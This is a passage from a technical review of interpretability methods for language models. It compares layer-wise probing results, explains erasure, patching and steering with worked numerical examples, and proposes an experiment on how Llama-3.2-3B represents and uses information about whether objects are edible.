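Context probably accounts for some of the difference, because a model may need many layers to distinguish the "wall" in "wall of silence" from a physical wall. Repeated nouns could also contribute, since the 25,000 sentences contain only 15,853 different nouns. If the same noun appeared in both the training and the test data, a probe could predict its fixed rating partly from the noun's identity. That would raise the correlation at every layer where the noun is easy to identify.

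### Relations, concepts and topics in longer texts

Probes for information about a whole text tend to peak in later layers than Bogdan's object probes because attention first has to bring that information to the token being probed, as in his filler experiment.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of short texts with the same structure, one of which expressed an abstract concept such as ambition or envy. They covered four concepts, with 8,296 to 15,350 texts each. They trained linear probes on the final token's vector at every layer of seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was close to 50% at the input embedding, as the researchers had expected, and well above 50% at every later layer.

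They also found that probes with fewer than 80 parameters were still accurate. To make such small probes, they first compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They computed those directions from other texts, without labels. The same step could help in the object experiment, where the probe has to fit 3,072 weights from 250 training objects.

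In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested 11 decoders with 124 million to 24 billion parameters. The inputs were abstracts of scientific papers in six fields, and SVMs classified each of the 15 pairs of fields from the last token's vector. Average accuracy rose almost to the final layer and ended slightly below 100%. The usual exception was computer science against electrical engineering. One of the decoders was Llama 3.2 3B. Bogdan also used SVMs on a model of that size and generation, but obtained a curve of the opposite shape.

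Separating the abstracts by topic does not depend on a few technical terms. Saglam and colleagues masked words in the abstracts, starting with the rarest, and tested the final layers of two larger models. Computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable with 10% of the keywords masked, but most other pairs of topics remained separable with up to 50–60% masked.

These accuracies may not be comparable with Bogdan's, because they were probably measured on the texts that the SVMs were fitted to. Saglam and colleagues used the SVM to test whether two sets of vectors are separable, and they set C to 10¹⁰, which practically forbids errors on the training texts. They also left out fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts, because some models' vectors have more coordinates than that, and an SVM could then trivially separate the texts it was fitted to.

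High training accuracy can still be informative when there are enough texts. Cover's count shows that a linear boundary in 3,072 dimensions can reproduce half of all labellings of 6,146 points. Two fields with 20,000 abstracts each give 40,000 points, far above that threshold, so an SVM could not separate them under random labels. The threshold rises to 10,242 points in the widest model, with 5,120 coordinates. Two fields with only 4,000 abstracts each would give 8,000 points, so their separability would show very little.

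If the figures are training accuracies, both curves could arise because the activations' effective number of dimensions grows with depth. With more dimensions, a classifier can fit its training data more closely, so training accuracy rises. With only 250 objects, its estimation errors also grow, so accuracy on new objects falls. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since information about the topic takes several layers to accumulate at the last token, but it is a reason not to treat the two curves as measurements of the same quantity.

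The wording of the test sentences considerably changed the curve for relations between words. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* trained its probes on sentences such as "The word A relates to B", with 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs. No word occurred in both the training and the test pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for antonyms reached 98%, and the average over all layers was 91%. The figures for synonyms were 74% and 72%, so the synonym curve was almost flat.

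*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* then tested the Llama probes on wordings not used in training. With "A occurs with B", accuracy across relations fell from 72% to 47% when averaged over the layers but rose from 84% to 92% at the best layer, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 45. With the two words alone, the average fell to 55% and the best layer to 74%. Apparently, some layers represent the relation in a way that works across sentences, while at others the probe had relied on details of the original wording. A similar test would be easy to add to the object experiment, by training on "An apple" and testing on "I saw an apple" with different objects.

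Changing the test inputs can also change which layer is best for probing in vision models. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. The best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe, although the models and labels stayed the same.

### Joining word pieces

If the early rise comes from joining the pieces of split words, as Bogdan suggested, a decoder has to join them at the last piece. Once attention has copied information from "app" to "le", the feed-forward part can respond to the combination by adding a vector for the fruit, much as it would if the vocabulary had an entry for the whole word. The vector at "app" is still compatible with "application".

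Averaging the pieces of a word, as both Bogdan's preprint and Tikhomirova and Wulff did, makes the effect of joining them harder to see. In a decoder, half of the average for "app" and "le" comes from a position that can never identify the fruit. In an encoder, both positions can use the whole word, so averaging loses less. This difference is another reason to be careful when comparing encoder and decoder curves.

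The share of split names also limits how much joining their pieces can raise average accuracy. Suppose 60 of the 300 names are split, and accuracy on them rises from 75% at layer 0 to 90% at layer 5, while accuracy on the other 240 stays at 88%. Overall accuracy then rises three points, from 85.4% to 88.4%. A much larger rise would need another explanation.

Results for layer 0 also vary between models for reasons that have little to do with later layers. In Li and colleagues' experiment on the Cambridge norms, input embeddings scored 56.5 in BERT-large but only 36.6 in RoBERTa-large, a model of similar size and design. The two models use different tokenizers, which may explain part of this gap. Scores in the last layer were much closer, at 60.8 and 57.2, and those in the best layer were 62.7 and 60.5. Almost any layer of BERT would therefore have given a similar result, while RoBERTa's scores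 rose steeply from the input embeddings.

Li and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the best layer depends on how many sentences one averages for each word, with later layers doing better when there are many. The number of sentences can therefore change which layer performs best even when the model, words and labels stay the same, although it seems to affect only noise.

### Peaks and centres

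Two studies can also disagree about the same curve because they summarise it differently. The peak is the simplest summary, but it depends on one layer. The centre of mass uses all of them. With accuracy aₗ at layer l, it is

Σ l·aₗ / Σ aₗ,

which one divides by the number of the last layer to get a relative depth between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Accuracy is 92% at layer 5 and 86% everywhere else. The peak is at 5/27, or 0.19. The centre of mass is

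(0.86 × 378 + 0.06 × 5) / (0.86 × 28 + 0.06) = 13.48,

where 378 is the sum of the layer numbers. This is a relative depth of 0.50. The six extra points at layer 5 have almost no influence, because the 86% that all the layers share outweighs them. The centres near 0.5 in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* came from this formula.

Tikhomirova and Wulff subtracted the lowest layer's score from every layer first. In the example, only layer 5 then has any weight, and the centre moves to 0.19. This is a clear improvement, but it makes the result depend on a single low score:

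| Accuracy by layer | Peak | Centre of mass | Centre after subtracting the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% at layer 5, 86% elsewhere | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| The same, except 85% at layer 27 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| The same, except 70% at layer 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

In the second row, one layer is one point lower, which could easily be sampling error with 300 objects. Every other layer then gains one point of weight, which moves the centre most of the way to the middle. The third row is closer to Bogdan's curve, which starts low at the input embedding. Its centre is in the middle even though its peak is early.

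The order of features in the survey may therefore partly reflect how much of each feature the input embedding already provides. If probes can read word frequency well at layer 0, the lowest score will be at a later layer, and the early layers will keep their weight. If probes can hardly read pleasantness at layer 0, all the later layers gain weight and the centre moves deeper. Such an order would still be real and could recur across models, but it would describe where each curve starts as much as where it peaks.

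Flat curves are also sensitive to how one prepares the activations. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four models for 16 categories of prompt, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, and ranked the categories by how early they became readable. The ranking from standardised activations correlated at only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and at 0.101 with the ranking from activations scaled to the same length. With only 215 prompts, chance differences probably explain much of the disagreement, and Bouwens recommends comparing only broad early, middle and late phases.

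That result is compatible with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that rescaling vectors hardly changes probe scores. If ten neighbouring layers have accuracies within half a point of each other, a one-point change at one layer can move the peak by up to nine layers.

### Subtracting a negative score

Selectivity works differently for R² than for accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy settles near chance, but R² on new words can fall well below zero. If the predictions ŷ have the right average and are unrelated to the shuffled values y, the squared errors add up the variation in both, so

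R² ≈ 1 − (var(y) + var(ŷ)) / var(y) = −var(ŷ) / var(y).

A regression that has learned nothing should always predict the average, which gives var(ŷ) = 0 and R² = 0. A negative R² means the regression has fitted noise in its training words, so its predictions for new words differ from the average but are less accurate than predicting the average every time.

In the survey, the shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity is the real R² minus the shuffled R², so overfitting raises a layer's selectivity by making the shuffled R² more negative. For example, a layer with a real R² of 0.50 and a shuffled R² of −0.05 has a selectivity of 0.55. A layer with 0.45 and −0.20 has a selectivity of 0.65, although its predictions are worse.

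Cross-validation should prevent this by choosing a very strong ridge penalty for shuffled values. But Tikhomirova and Wulff limited the penalty to values between 1,000 and 10,000, and a score of −0.58 suggests that even the strongest penalty was sometimes too weak. Overfitting is a particular risk for the four decoders with more than 5,000 coordinates, because each regression had only 3,200 training words.

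The plain R² results show that the subtraction used to compute selectivity hardly affects the gain from context. In decoders, the best layer was rarely in the last fifth of the layers by either measure (0.86% of cases by selectivity and 0.52% by plain R²). In encoders, it was there in 7.41% of cases by selectivity but 29.66% by plain R². Late encoder layers are therefore often the best place to read a word's features when judged by how well the regression predicts, but rarely when judged by selectivity, which adds a bonus for overfitting.

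The finding for decoders is more relevant to Llama, and it still holds when the score is changed. A simple fix for future studies would be to allow much stronger penalties, so that the shuffled R² is close to zero at every layer, or to treat any negative shuffled score as zero.

### The studies compared

The table lists the main results by the input each study gave the model and the property its probe predicted. Several choices differ between rows, so the table cannot show which one moves the peak. It does show that probing curves do not always peak early. The result closest to Bogdan's is for word identity, and the furthest is for topics, where one of the models was also a Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters.

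| Study | Model size | Input | Label | Probe | Where scores were highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan | 3B | "An apple" | 20 yes/no object properties | SVM | 7–25% of depth |
| Li and Subramani | BERT Base to 7B | words in six languages | word identity | linear | early, then weakening |
| Li and Subramani | BERT Base to 7B | words in six languages | inflection | linear | readable throughout |
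| Tikhomirova and Wulff | 0.3–0.6B encoders, 14–32B decoders | word alone | 58 graded features | ridge regression | later than with context, never the final layer |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | the same | word in a template or 50 sentences | 58 graded features | ridge regression | broad, never the final layer |
| *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* | several sizes | prompts built from rated words | more or less concrete | linear | middle layers |
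| *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* | 8–20B | nouns in Wikipedia sentences | concreteness in context | correlation with ratings | rising in later layers |
| *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* | 70M, 124M and 8B | word pairs in a sentence | type of relation | logistic regression | broad, with unstable peaks |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues | 0.5–9B | final token of a short text | four abstract concepts | linear | after the input embedding |
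| Saglam and colleagues | 124M–24B | last token of an abstract | scientific field | SVM | towards the final layers |

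## Interventions and behavioural tests: whether the model uses the property

The surveys compare where probes can read a property, and interventions test whether the model uses it. A probe can easily read a property from activations that the model never uses for information about that property.

### Information that a task does not need

The clearest early demonstration is *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020). They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They made similar versions in which all subjects or all objects were singular, with between 43,178 and 102,452 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random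 samples of the original data.

They then trained probes to predict tense and number from the models' sentence vectors, using new sentences in which these properties varied. The table gives the results for a recurrent network, which processes words in order, with its vectors averaged over each sentence. Always guessing the same answer would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied / constant in training | Random starting vectors: property varied / constant in training |
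|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% / 82.8% | 63.8% / 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% / 78.8% | 68.5% / 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% / 75.5% | 63.9% / 63.8% |

The probe was almost equally accurate whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but accuracy was still above 50% without them. The control was slightly imperfect because the automatic tense labels matched an established set of labels on only 89% of sentences.

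Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment, which used strings of letters. The model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. The probe was less accurate on models with smaller vectors, which suggests that spare capacity lets models retain irrelevant information.

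Knowing what people eat helps to predict the next word after "For lunch she had a", so Llama-3.2-3B probably uses edibility somewhere. It is much less certain that the model uses the information a probe detects at the object's name in layers 2–7.

### Erasure, patching and steering

Erasure removes the part of an activation h that lies along a direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

For h = (3,1) and w = (1,0), the dot product is 3 and ‖w‖² is 1, so h′ = (3,1) − 3(1,0) = (0,1). After the same change to every object's vector, a probe with weights w gives every object the same score. If the model also gets worse at questions about edibility, that is some evidence that it was using this direction.

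A newly trained probe may still succeed after erasure. Suppose edible objects have the activation (3,1) and inedible ones (−3,−1). Erasing the first number leaves (0,1) and (0,−1), which a new probe can tell apart by the second number. Iterative erasure trains a probe, erases its direction and repeats until a new probe does hardly better than a constant guess, but each round removes more of the vector.

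Closed-form erasure, of which LEACE is the best-known method, computes the change from the data without training a series of probes. It makes the two classes' average activations equal while changing the activations as little as possible. On that data, logistic regression can then do no better than predict the base rate for every object. But a non-linear layer may still recover the property. In the exclusive-or example, both classes already have the same average, (½, ½), so closed-form erasure would change nothing, although one hidden unit is enough to make the property linearly readable.

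Patching replaces an activation from one text with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a researcher might run the model on a question about an apple and save the vector at " apple" after layer 5, then run the same question about a hammer, replacing the vector at " hammer" after layer 5 with the saved one. If the model now answers that people can eat a hammer, its answer depended on the vector at that position and layer.

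Patching the apple's whole vector into the hammer's position transfers everything about the apple, including its colour and size, so it does not isolate edibility. For a single-token noun, patching at layer 0 is the same as typing a different word. At later layers, more of the following tokens have already copied information about the hammer, so patching its position has less effect. The best layer for patching will therefore usually be an early one, whatever the property.

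Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation, h′ = h + αd. A common choice for d is the average activation of edible objects minus that of inedible ones. With α = 1, this moves the average activation of inedible objects to that of edible ones. Larger values can push activations outside the range that the model normally produces, so a change in output may then be weak evidence of how the model normally processes objects.

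### Erasing grammatical information from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative erasure with linear SVMs to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They first erased each property after the last layer, just before word prediction. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions from BERT's 768-coordinate vectors. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly when it could see them in the input.

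| Property | Probe accuracy (constant guess) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
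| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The properties in the last two rows are readable but apparently unused at that point. Probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than a constant guess, yet erasing them did no harm. Erasing broad part of speech, by contrast, did much more damage than the random control.

Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, but their test on hidden words provides no evidence for this. Erasing grammatical relations meant erasing almost the whole vector, and erasing random directions did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words, both kinds of erasure reduced its accuracy to 4.67%.

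Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.87), but a test on only six properties could easily miss a moderate correlation.

The drop in accuracy also depended heavily on the word being predicted. In the hidden-word test, erasing broad part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Edibility probably matters to an even smaller share of words, so a test should use prompts directly about eating, because an average over ordinary text could hide the effect.

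Erasing a property at earlier layers showed that the layer where probes read it best can differ from the layer where the model uses it most. For hidden words, probes read broad part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, probe accuracy was above 80% at every layer, but the damage peaked at layer 11, where erasure caused a drop 41 percentage points larger than the random control did.

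Later layers could also restore what the researchers had erased. When they erased broad part of speech from visible words at one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in subsequent layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasure in the second half of the model. The same could happen in Llama, since a vector without a readable edibility direction may still identify the apple, and later layers could infer edibility from that. So even if erasure at layer 5 had no effect, the model might still use edibility.

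### Removing more than the property

Erasure may also damage information that the researcher did not mean to change. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that an SVM can put weight on an unrelated feature even if the property's own features separate the classes perfectly. This happens when the unrelated feature predicts the label for the objects closest to the boundary.

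Suppose the first coordinate represents edibility and the second represents whether something is natural (positive) or manufactured (negative). These are invented activations for four objects:

| Object | Activation | After erasing the SVM's direction |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| bread | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| soap | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| ivy | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first coordinate alone classifies all four objects correctly, with w = (1,0) and a margin of 2. The second coordinate has no correlation with edibility across the four objects, but it matches the label for the apple and the soap, which are closest to the boundary. The SVM therefore learns w = (½,½), which widens the margin to 2.83.

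Erasing this direction makes the representations of apple and soap identical, so later layers can no longer distinguish the natural object from the manufactured one. Bread and ivy still differ in edibility. The procedure has therefore removed only some of the information about edibility, its target, while damaging information about whether objects are natural. If the model then got worse at questions about what is natural, one could wrongly conclude that it had been using edibility to answer them.

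Kumar and colleagues tested erasure by building classifiers that did not use a given property and then erasing that property. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Erasing the property should not have changed this classifier's accuracy, but repeated erasure reduced it to the level of random guessing whenever the property was correlated with the right answer in the data used for erasure. In two tests on tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

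Stopping the erasure early did not reliably help. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the property to remove. When accuracy first dropped, the classifier depended more on sentence length than before erasure, because the projections had mixed the two kinds of information.

This is a serious objection to amnesic probing, and the random control does not address it, because random directions will rarely coincide with a correlated feature. Elazar and colleagues ran another control that helps more, in which they gave BERT the true labels after erasure and retrained the part that predicts words. Accuracy on visible words returned to 97% for broad part of speech and 96% for named entities, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. So erasing part of speech or named entities probably removed little else that mattered, though retraining may have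 compensated for some damage.

The risk of correlated features is high for edibility, because edible things also differ from other objects in size, origin, smell and how often people mention them in kitchens. The category-balanced objects proposed earlier would reduce these correlations but probably not eliminate them.

### A probe's weights and the model's direction

Even without accidental correlations, the weights that best predict a property can differ from the direction in which the property changes the activations. Haufe and colleagues made this point about classifiers for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014).

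In the earlier example, an unrelated z of +3 or −3 obscured edibility (p = ±1) in the coordinate p + z. If a second coordinate contains z alone, the edible objects are at (4,3) and (−2,−3), and the inedible ones are at (2,3) and (−4,−3). Changing an object from inedible to edible adds (2,0), but the SVM's weights are (1,−1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels z and leaves p. The second coordinate gets as much weight as the first even though it contains no information about edibility.

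This matters when using the weights to steer the model. Adding (2,0) to the inedible object at (2,3) gives (4,3), which is a normal edible object. Adding (1,−1) gives (3,2), which the SVM also classifies as edible, but no real object has that activation. The model's response to that activation may be hard to interpret.

In this case, multiplying w by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, recovers the direction of change. Σ has rows (10,9) and (9,9), so Σ(1,−1) = (1,0). The difference between the class averages gives the same direction more simply. It also gives the pure edibility direction in the soap and ivy example, because half of the objects in each class are natural. If most edible objects were natural, the difference would include naturalness too.

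None of these calculations identifies the direction that the model uses. Later layers have their own weights and might use only the first coordinate, or neither.

### Where interventions work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison between the layers where a property can be read and the layers where steering is effective. Billa gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," and steered it towards a chosen answer using the difference between average activations. Billa measured the effect as the increase in the probability of that answer.

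One way he chose the steering layer was to pick the layer where a trained logistic regression probe was most accurate. Another was to use the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which token scores highest. The table gives the effects for the three prompt types with enough data.

| Prompts | Best of all layers | Layer with the best trained probe | Layer with the best logit-lens accuracy |
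|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | +0.350 | +0.004 | +0.350 |
| Arithmetic | +0.130 | +0.113 | +0.130 |
| Geography | +0.084 | +0.034 | +0.084 |

For sequences, steering did almost nothing at the layer where the probe was most accurate. But the probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so tiny differences may have determined which one ranked best. The experiment shows that high probe accuracy is not enough for steering to work, but it is weaker evidence about cases where accuracy clearly peaks at one layer. For arithmetic, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe worked nearly as well as steering at the best layer.

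The effect sizes are also uncertain. The target for sequences was "November", the answer to only 10 prompts, and another comparison in Billa's preprint gives +0.157 for steering sequences at the same layer.

The logit lens did better partly because it measures whether an activation already points towards the right output token, which is close to what steering depends on. In Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy was zero in layers 0–15 for all five main types of prompt. Both its accuracy and the effect of steering rose with depth, but they remained correlated (r = 0.51) after Billa controlled for depth.

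The best layer for changing edibility depends on the token position, just as the peak did in Bogdan's filler experiment. The logit lens here measures activations from which the model is about to produce the answer, so it doesn't show that edibility should be changed in the last few layers at the object's name. In a question about an apple, the answer comes several tokens after " apple", and attention has to move the information between them. A change at " apple" in the last layer cannot affect the answer, because no later layer can carry it there.

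In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) examined how the direction for a concept changes with depth, using 17 concepts in 29 models. He divided each model's layers into regions around the peaks in class separation. The directions at the first and last layers of a region had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Estimation error would explain very little of this change, since its measured effect lowered the similarity only to 0.970.

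The old direction can persist even when its similarity to the new one is low. Suppose the difference between the class averages is (1,0) at layer 5 and later layers add (0,3) to it. The new difference is (1,3), whose cosine similarity with the old one is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, although the class averages are still as far apart along the first coordinate. It is therefore better to estimate the direction again at each layer when intervening.

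Directions from just after a region did better than directions from its peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, but this was because they came from deeper layers. When Henry compared those layers with others at similar depth, they did better in only 263 combinations, which is no better than chance, so the result is not evidence against using the peak. In his ablations, erasing the concept's direction reduced the separation between classes in the activations by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The effect was therefore specific to those directions, but it is not evidence that the model's answers depend on them, because the ablations did not measure what the model wrote.

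Steering experiments by Li and Subramani have the same limitation. Adding a direction for a word's inflection changed a classifier's predictions by 0.9–1.0 on average, close to the maximum. In the Qwen2.5 models, the effect dropped to 0.6–0.7 at some layers. They measured the effect with classifiers, so the result shows that steering can move activations across a classifier's boundary, but not that the model would then write a different form of the word.

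In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) measured both the probe and the output in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller relative of Bogdan's model. They replaced the feed-forward parts with networks in which only a few features are active at a time, and traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which to the next token. Then they removed the features that contributed to only one of the two.

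For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features specific to the probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features specific to the token changed the token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. Results for toxicity in Llama were similar. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness in Gemma, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases.

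The zeros are less surprising given that Palit and colleagues had excluded every feature they had traced to the next token. The next token in these texts may also have had little to do with toxicity, in which case changing the toxicity score should not change the token. Removing the features that support both the probe and the next token lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 66 points and changed the token in 38% of cases, so the model does use some of the features that support the probe.

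According to these studies, a property can be readable without affecting the output. Their results differ on where interventions work best. BERT's hidden-word results point to an early layer as well as the last one, while the Gemma results point to late layers. Some of that difference must come from the positions and outcomes tested, so none of the studies predicts the best layer for intervening on edibility at an object's name.

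### Choosing which object has a property

Before looking for the layer that supports an answer, one should check that the model can give the answer. The property test *COMPS* does this without a probe by comparing the probability of the same property phrase after two objects. For edibility, one could compare the probability of "can be eaten" after "A salmon" and after "A starfish" (my example). The model is correct if the phrase is more probable after "A salmon", and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

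The 22 language models in the original tests did well when the two objects were very different but less well when the objects were similar. A harder version introduced a made-up word, as in "A wug is a salmon. Therefore, a wug can be eaten." Models often transferred the property to the new word, but adding distracting information lowered many models' accuracy, sometimes to below chance.

Only pairs of similar objects test edibility itself, because a model could use the objects' categories to answer the others. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores don't show what Llama-3.2-3B can do.

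Billa's tests of Gemma-2-2B, a more recent small model, included 25 pairs of opposite properties. The highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer was 37.5% for "metal" against "wood", and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.167. For "edible" against "inedible", accuracy was zero at every layer over 184 prompts, and Billa reports no steering effect. Accuracy was also zero for "dangerous" against "safe", where the largest steering effect was 0.001.

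This does not show that Gemma lacks information about what is edible. An answer counted as correct only if the exact word was the most probable of about 256,000 tokens, and "delicious" or "a" may have been more probable. *COMPS* avoids this problem by comparing only the probabilities of two options. Billa also had to leave the edibility pair out of his tests on the Pythia models, because their tokenizer splits "inedible" into more than one token. A yes-or-no question would avoid both problems.

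### An experiment for edibility

The following experiment would test whether Llama-3.2-3B uses the edibility information that probes read most accurately in layers 2–7.

1. Use the category-balanced objects described earlier, such as salmon and starfish, and keep those with single-token names. Use half of them to train probes and estimate directions, and the other half to test interventions.
2. Write each text as "The salmon: can people eat it? Answer yes or no:". Because the question comes after the object, the activations at " salmon" are the same as in the two-word text "The salmon", and the probe results apply directly.
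3. Record log P(yes) − log P(no) for each object. Ask a reversed question as well, such as whether the object is inedible, to detect a general shift towards "yes". Continue only if the model distinguishes edible from inedible objects within the same category.
4. Find the layer with the highest cross-validated probe accuracy on the first half of the objects. Choose control layers in advance, for example 0, 12 and 20, or simply test all 28.
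5. At each layer, replace the inedible object's vector with that of an edible object from the same category. This shows how much the answer still depends on that position.
6. At each layer, compute the average difference between edible and inedible objects within categories, and add it to the inedible objects' vectors. Subtract it from the edible ones in a separate run.
7. Repeat step 6 with random directions of the same length, and with the direction for another property. Also ask unrelated questions, such as whether the object is heavy.

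The object's position matters less in deeper layers, so the comparison between layers should use the effect of adding the edibility direction as a share of the effect of replacing the object's whole vector. In an invented example, replacing the vector for "starfish" with that of "salmon" at layer 5 raises the score by 3.0, and adding the edibility direction raises it by 1.5, a share of 50%. If the changes at layer 12 were 2.0 and 0.6, the share would be 30%. The share is too unstable to use where replacing the whole vector has hardly any effect.

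| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The share is highest in layers 2–7, and neither random directions nor unrelated questions show a similar effect | Supports the claim that the most readable layers contain the version of the property that the model uses most directly |
| The share is about the same in layers 2–7 and at layer 12 | The model can use the property, but the accuracy peak has no special role |
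| The share is clearly higher outside layers 2–7 | Undercuts the use of peak accuracy to find the most important layer |
| Replacing the vector works, but adding the direction does not | The model may answer from other information about the object, or use edibility in a different direction |
| Answers to unrelated questions change as much | The direction is not specific to edibility |

Successful steering would show that the direction can change the answer, but the model might not normally rely on it. One could test this by erasing the direction, so that edible and inedible objects have the same average position along it, and checking whether the answers become less accurate. If they do not, later layers may be restoring the direction, so it would be worth erasing it at every layer from the peak onwards, using each layer's own estimate. Comparisons between layers should use paired differences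 for each object, as with probe accuracy.

Bogdan did not do this experiment because he never changed the activations. Billa's edibility prompts cover a similar subject, but he reports no steering results for them and did not test whether the best layer for probing the object's name is also the best layer for changing the answer.
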